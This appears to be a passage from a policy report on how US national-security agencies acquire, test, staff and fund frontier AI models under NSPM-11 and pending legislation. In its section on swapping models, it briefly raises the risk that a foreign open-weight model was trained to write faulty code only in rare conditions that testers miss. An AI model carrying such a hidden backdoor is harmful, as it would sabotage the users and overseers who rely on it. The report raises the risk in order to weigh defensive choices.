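Developers and officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret. A company that knew the questions could train a model to answer them, and a foreign intelligence service would learn which abilities most worry the U.S. government. Those reasons don't apply to the list of participating companies, the number of models tested or the rules for choosing trusted partners. When the administration kept its framework private in August, lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" AI strategy (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

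Choosing trusted partners also creates a risk of favouritism. A bank that gets a powerful model a month early can repair its software before its competitors do, and officials help decide which bank gets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) presents a proposal to publish the selection criteria and add independent assessment. Both would cost little. Trump's order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate, which partly offsets large firms' advantage.

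Favouritism among the labs would be harder to prove. A lab that shared its models early might get contracts sooner simply because officials had already tested them. The best safeguard is probably to offer every lab the same test and have every agency accept the results when it buys AI, so that a lab that took part late would not start from zero.

Allies lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overnight in June. Hendrix reports alarm in foreign capitals about relying on American AI when Washington can revoke access case by case. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* argues that such restrictions also waste a chance to repair software, because defenders are better off when the best tools are widely available to them, even if some attackers get them too. That argument is strong for flaws defenders can fix in days, but weaker for a power company that can install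 repairs only twice a year.

Allies could get their own priority for access to American models. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests some of these models before release, and Anthropic gave Mythos to organizations in other countries. The Hoover Institution (2024) published a proposal to design the whole defensive effort with allies from the start, since foreign leaders will also put their own countries first. Trump has ordered the State Department to work with allies on threats from foreign AI, but that differs from promising them continued access to American models.

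### Public ownership as the limiting case

Government ownership of the labs could give agencies the newest models first and on their own terms. A Cairo Review article describes nationalization as the far end of a continuum. Governments first require companies to report what they are building, then attach conditions to releases, and then bring the labs into classified work with priority access to chips and power. They take ownership only if those steps fail or a crisis intervenes. The article lists four events that could push Washington along this continuum: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a leap that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

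A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and in June Trump showed interest in public stakes in leading labs. The government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. A minority stake in a lab would give the government a share of the profits and perhaps some influence, but not the right to install a model on a secret network.

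Supporters of nationalization can point to the Manhattan Project, in which the government controlled what was built and how fast. Nationalization would end disputes like the one with Anthropic, because no private company could refuse a lawful use. It might also protect model weights better, since counterintelligence is a state function. Hegseth's point about unelected executives would be stronger if a model were comparable to a nuclear weapon.

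Nationalizing the labs would be difficult in practice. The government would have to compensate the owners, and the labs are tied into cloud contracts, energy deals and products with huge numbers of customers. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War, so a president would probably need a new law. Many researchers would leave, and some would go to competitors abroad.

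Nationalization could also slow the AI progress that agencies want to use, because it would weaken the commercial income and competition that drive it. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing could take over its labs far more easily than Washington could, but prefers to steer them because a lab that lost its best researchers and answered to bureaucrats could fall behind despite privileged access to state computing.

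Public ownership of the labs would not make agencies ready to use the models, because they would still have to prepare their data and staff. It might give agencies access to new models sooner, because the government could build a classified version alongside the public one, but agencies can get much of that benefit by paying a private lab to do the same. The best argument for public ownership is therefore that the government could control who may have a dangerous model, so the case for it depends much more on how dangerous the models become than on how slowly agencies install them.

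## Building the government's own capacity

The government could get some of the control that nationalization is meant to provide without owning a lab. It could own computers cleared for classified work, test models itself, hire people who understand them, and design its software so that one company's model can replace another's. This would leave the government less dependent on any single supplier than the other remedies would, but it is slow, and much of it needs money that Congress has not appropriated. The government would still buy its chips and most of its models from companies.

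### What Trump ordered

The White House ordered most of these pieces in NSPM-11, and each would shorten a different part of the wait for a usable model.

The first was a roadmap for computing power. Trump's science adviser and budget director had 90 days to plan "adequate access" for the whole national security enterprise, including new high-security AI facilities. Spare capacity would cut access lag directly and let agencies train models further on secret data, which they can't send to an ordinary commercial data centre. The America First Policy Institute suggests a site cleared for top-secret work with the equivalent of at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 3,500 times the 28 chips Central Command obtained in 2025.

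The roadmap was also to include an AI test range. The memorandum doesn't describe the range, but it would presumably let testers try a new model on mock networks and realistic data as soon as the model arrived. The range would save time only if the services accepted its results instead of repeating the tests.

Agencies also had to set up joint exchanges of data and models that staff can reach from several enclaves, or separate secure networks. If one agency adapts a model to read satellite images, another could copy it instead of building its own. Exchanges would help with access and absorption. However, pooled data is more sensitive than the separate datasets, and someone still has to explain what each column means.

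The order for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve concerns outside experts whom agencies could call on "as needed". This arrangement suits an emergency, such as a wave of break-ins by a new model, better than the routine work of installing software.

The last piece, a training curriculum, is aimed at absorption and has to reach far more people than earlier efforts did. According to the America First Policy Institute, a government-wide AI course for procurement staff drew fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, while the Pentagon alone has 186,000 such staff. Even if every registration had come from the Pentagon, the course would have reached at most about 8% of its procurement staff.

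| Order | Due in 2026 | Public result by early December | Needs money Congress has not voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing roadmap, section 4(b) | 3 September | None apparent | Not to write it, but to build the facilities |
| AI test range, section 4(b) | 3 September, as part of the roadmap | None apparent | Yes |
| Data and model exchanges, section 4(f) | 3 October | Unclear | Probably not to begin |
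| Expert reserve, section 5(b) | 3 October, to "initiate efforts" | None apparent | Yes, to pay and vet members |
| Curriculum, section 5(c) | 3 October | Unclear | Probably not |

Officials may have met the deadlines without making the results public. Trump did not order them to publish any of these items, and some may be classified. The reserve's deadline was also easy to meet, since a first planning meeting would count as initiating an effort.

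### The $46 billion request

The administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The request was part of a separate $350 billion package meant to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027* reported, citing Breaking Defense, that lawmakers had not advanced the package when Senate appropriators released their own defence bill this autumn. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defence appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to a news item in Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*.

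The Senate bill would move nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget, but most of that seems to be for purposes other than AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts and $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system. If both sums come wholly from the package, about $19 billion remains for everything else, so the bill would cover at most two-fifths of the AI request and probably much less.

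The two sides also disagree about how far defence can rely on one-time money. The Pentagon says reconciliation suits large, one-time investments. Senate appropriators reply in their *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that "one-time infusions of cash alone" won't achieve their priorities. One-time money suits a data centre better than munitions, which the military buys every year. But the data centre's chips would age within a few years, and it would need electricity and staff for as long as it ran.

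Temporary government funding expires on 11 December. The America First Policy Institute thinks builders could finish a secure site in as little as 18 months. If Congress approved the money by the December deadline and construction started at once, the site could open as early as June 2028.

### What the defence bill would change

Congress also passes an annual defence authorization act, which sets policy but leaves the money to a separate spending law. The act can therefore remove obstacles to building capacity but does not fund it. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version late on 4 June, the night before Trump signed NSPM-11, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that in mid-November Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and defence spending "at the same time".

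The most relevant provisions are in a subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. They could change or be removed before a final vote.

- Section 1512 would order the CDAO to create a framework for quickly installing, approving and governing AI models on department-wide platforms.
- Section 1511 would let the Pentagon use any of its main types of funds for software throughout its life, which would largely remove the "color of money" problem.
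- Section 1521 would require a roadmap for modernizing top-secret networks, including their AI computing.
- Section 213 would require a directory of the country's test sites within 180 days. It would allow regional test hubs but not require them.

The first two would help soonest because neither needs a new building. A framework set in law would also outlast Hegseth's strategy, which his successor could drop.

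The Senate's version would require a department-wide forecast of demand for AI, with briefings to Congress starting on 15 September 2027, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation. Planners need such a forecast to know how much computing capacity to build, but the briefings would start a year after Trump's computing roadmap was due.

### Swapping one model for another

Cyber Command wants to be able to change models whenever a better one appears. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, outlined the plan in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*. It works roughly as follows:

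1. The command tries out commercial AI with its first dedicated AI budget, which it received in 2026.
2. It builds infrastructure that works with any model, whoever made it.
3. Operators choose a model for the job, even "an open-source made-in-China model or something very boutique".
4. The command works out beforehand what the model must leave alone, such as hospitals and schools, and tests that it obeys.
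5. People supervise the model in use. Novotny ruled out fully autonomous deployment.

He didn't explain how the infrastructure works. Commercial software usually relies on a gateway, which receives requests from every tool and passes them to whichever model is installed. Engineers can then switch models by changing one connection instead of dozens. A gateway could have saved the Pentagon time when it was replacing Claude in 2026.

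Even with a gateway, switching models takes work. Instructions that staff wrote for one model may work badly with another. Any extra training an agency gave the old model stays in that model's weights, so engineers have to repeat it for the new one. Testers have to repeat their checks that the model stays within its limits, and staff have to learn where the new model goes wrong.

Suppose the command keeps three companies' models ready and each company releases a new one every 49 days, the median gap in 2026. That makes about 22 releases a year. If one team needs two weeks to test each release, testing takes up about 45 weeks of its year. If operators need two hours to get used to each version, anyone who uses all three companies' models spends more than a working week a year relearning them. At the recent pace of progress, skipping one release would leave the command with a model that can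 handle tasks only about three-quarters as long as those the newest model can handle. For routine work, then, it might reasonably skip every other release.

An agency can reduce these costs by keeping its own training data and its own test questions with correct answers. It can reuse both with the next model, and NSPM-11's exchanges would be a natural place to share them.

Novotny's openness to Chinese models is harder to assess. The developer of a downloaded model can't switch it off, and a model on an isolated network can't send data back to its developer. But the developer could have trained it to write faulty code in rare circumstances that testers might never reproduce. There is a good case for running such models in a laboratory to learn what Chinese hackers can do with them, but a much weaker one for using them in operations.

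### Commercial, open-weight or military-built

Infrastructure for swapping models is only useful if agencies have alternatives, which come from three main sources. Commercial frontier models are the strongest, but their makers set conditions on their use and know more than the buyer about how they work. Emil Michael described "a whoa moment" among Pentagon leaders when, by his account, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its models in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* also quotes OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan as saying that the company's classified contract limits deployment to the cloud. She presented this as a safeguard, because a model in a data centre can't go directly into a weapon, but it also means that soldiers can't use the model when they lose their connection.

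In *A retired general's warning*, Robert Dees (2026), a retired Army major general, argues for open models that the government and its allies can "control, audit, and deploy without external constraint". He suggests that the government could develop them itself, work with research institutions or sponsor open-weight models for defence. He compares AI to ships and weapons, which he says the country builds for itself. But private companies build most American warships, under contracts that give the Navy far more say over the design than an AI customer has. So his comparison supports buying a model on stricter terms at least as well as it supports a government-built one.

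An agency that uses open models gives up some capability. The Cipher Brief estimates that Chinese open models lag the best models by three to seven months. At the recent pace of progress, that lag means the best model can handle tasks 1.7 to 3.4 times as long, which matters more for cyber teams than for translators. An agency that refuses Chinese models on security grounds may give up more, since American open-weight models have usually been weaker than closed ones. Agencies can also only partly audit open models. Anyone can run and probe an open-weight model, but its maker may not have published the training data, and nobody can yet determine a model's intentions from its parameters.

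Start-ups run or financed by veterans offer models built for military work. Smack Technologies has raised $32 million and trains its AI on combat-related data. "There is no training set for World War Three, right?" its co-founder Andrew Markoff told Defense One. He says commercial language models can't do the timing and geographic calculations needed to coordinate sensors, aircraft and munitions. That may be true of a model on its own, but a commercial model could pass those calculations to ordinary planning software, as people do.

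Jason Rathje of webAI, another such company, says defence customers want control of the model, the data and the infrastructure. Smack is also building products for remote battlefields. The Army's Project ARIA is a similar effort inside government to develop models and tools for soldiers' own problems.

Sherman Williams, whose firm AIN Ventures invests in defence start-ups, argues that a model "85% as capable" that works on a poor network beats a better one in a data centre that soldiers can't reach. He doesn't say how he measured the 85%. All three men have a financial interest in the answer, though Iran's targeting of an Amazon data centre in Bahrain supports their point about the risk of relying on distant computers.

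| Source | Capability given up | Control gained | What the agency still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial frontier model | None, except versions the company withholds | Little beyond its own data, its network and the timing of updates | The company's terms and its next release |
| Open-weight model run by the government | About three to seven months, by The Cipher Brief's estimate for Chinese models | A permanent copy that it can modify and run anywhere | Someone else's decision to publish the next version |
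| Model built for military use | Perhaps 15% in general ability, by Williams's unsupported figure | Military data, offline use and a supplier that works mainly for defence | The start-up's survival and, often, an open-weight model underneath |

The last two rows overlap more than the start-ups' sales pitch suggests. Williams says these companies "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI" and are mostly adapting open-source models for classified settings. If the best open models fell further behind, or their makers stopped publishing them, the military versions would probably fall behind too.

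A sensible agency would use more than one source of AI models. Cyber teams need the strongest model they can get, while a unit that expects jamming needs one that runs on its own equipment. For an ordinary office, an open-weight model is most useful as a fallback, because a supplier has less power to dictate terms when it knows its customer can leave.

### The national laboratories

The Energy Department's national laboratories offer a middle path, in which the government owns the site, the computers and the data while a company supplies the model. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. The laboratories have decades of scientific records and can produce new data by simulating, for example, how weapon materials degrade. AI companies are running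 short of good training data, so they have a reason to cooperate beyond the fee.

In NSPM-11, Trump told the Energy Secretary to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, his programme for using AI in science, but set no deadline. The department is building data centres under the programme, including Solstice, a joint project with Nvidia and Oracle. Solstice was due to open in 2026 with about the capacity that the America First Policy Institute recommends for a secure site, and the institute cites it as a precedent for this kind of partnership with companies. A centre built for open research would need separate approval, and probably rebuilding, before it could hold secret data.

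The laboratories already have cleared scientists and large computers, which most agencies lack, so they could install a new model early and work out the problems for other agencies. But an intelligence analyst in Virginia can't use a model on Venado unless the exchanges or a similar arrangement get it to her network. OpenAI still owns its models, so the laboratory doesn't control the licence terms even though it controls the machine. Congress has also been cautious about spending, giving the department $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with industry, about a third of one percent of what the administration now wants for AI infrastructure.

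CSIS warns that the partnerships give attackers more ways in. The laboratories keep their classified weapons work on isolated networks, but the surrounding research systems are less protected. A spy who only wanted a company's AI secrets could appear to be probing nuclear systems, and Washington might retaliate more harshly than it would for ordinary theft. The threat of harsher retaliation could deter some attackers, but it makes a misunderstanding more dangerous. CSIS recommends that the laboratories keep their most sensitive data to themselves, which would be safer but would limit what could be shared through the new exchanges.

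### What the government can pay

The government needs people to run the data centres, write the tests and judge whether a swap is worthwhile, and the Pentagon is already short of them. The America First Policy Institute puts the limit on ordinary federal salaries at $195,200, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000. Agencies can offer bonuses of up to 50% of salary with approval from the Office of Personnel Management. But total pay normally can't exceed $250,600, so an engineer on the top salary could keep only $55,400 of a $97,600 bonus.

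Paying 1,000 engineers $500,000 instead of $195,200 would cost about $305 million a year, less than 1% of the infrastructure request. The obstacle to closing this gap is therefore mostly the law on federal pay. A few star researchers would still be too expensive, since Meta has reportedly offered packages worth up to $1.5 billion, but agencies don't need them to install and test a model.

In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to use the special hiring and pay powers they already have. One hiring route is Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, so low pay doesn't deter everyone. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon now uses it to recruit engineers.

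Tech Force avoids the ordinary hiring process, which takes about 100 days, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. But its recruits still need security clearances, which typically take months or more. A recruit on a one-year term who waits six months for a clearance can do classified work for only half the term.

Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. A part-time reserve could avoid some of these problems. Under an existing rule, outside experts can work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. But this arrangement creates a conflict of interest, since an engineer at one lab might judge a competitor's model.

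Trump's version of the reserve has no funding or law behind it, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* A future president could cancel it as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's memorandum. ARI wants Congress to charter a reserve whose members already have clearances, and to exempt AI specialists in national security from the pay caps, as Congress has done for some cyber staff. The House draft is more modest. It would set up pilot programmes for recruiting and require people in critical purchasing jobs to prove their skills, including AI literacy, instead of just finishing a course.

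ARI also proposes paying for graduate degrees in AI in return for government service, which would recruit people before the pay gap becomes so wide. But even if Congress created the scholarships in time for autumn 2027, the first students on two-year degrees would not start work until 2029, a year after a large secure data centre could open at the earliest.
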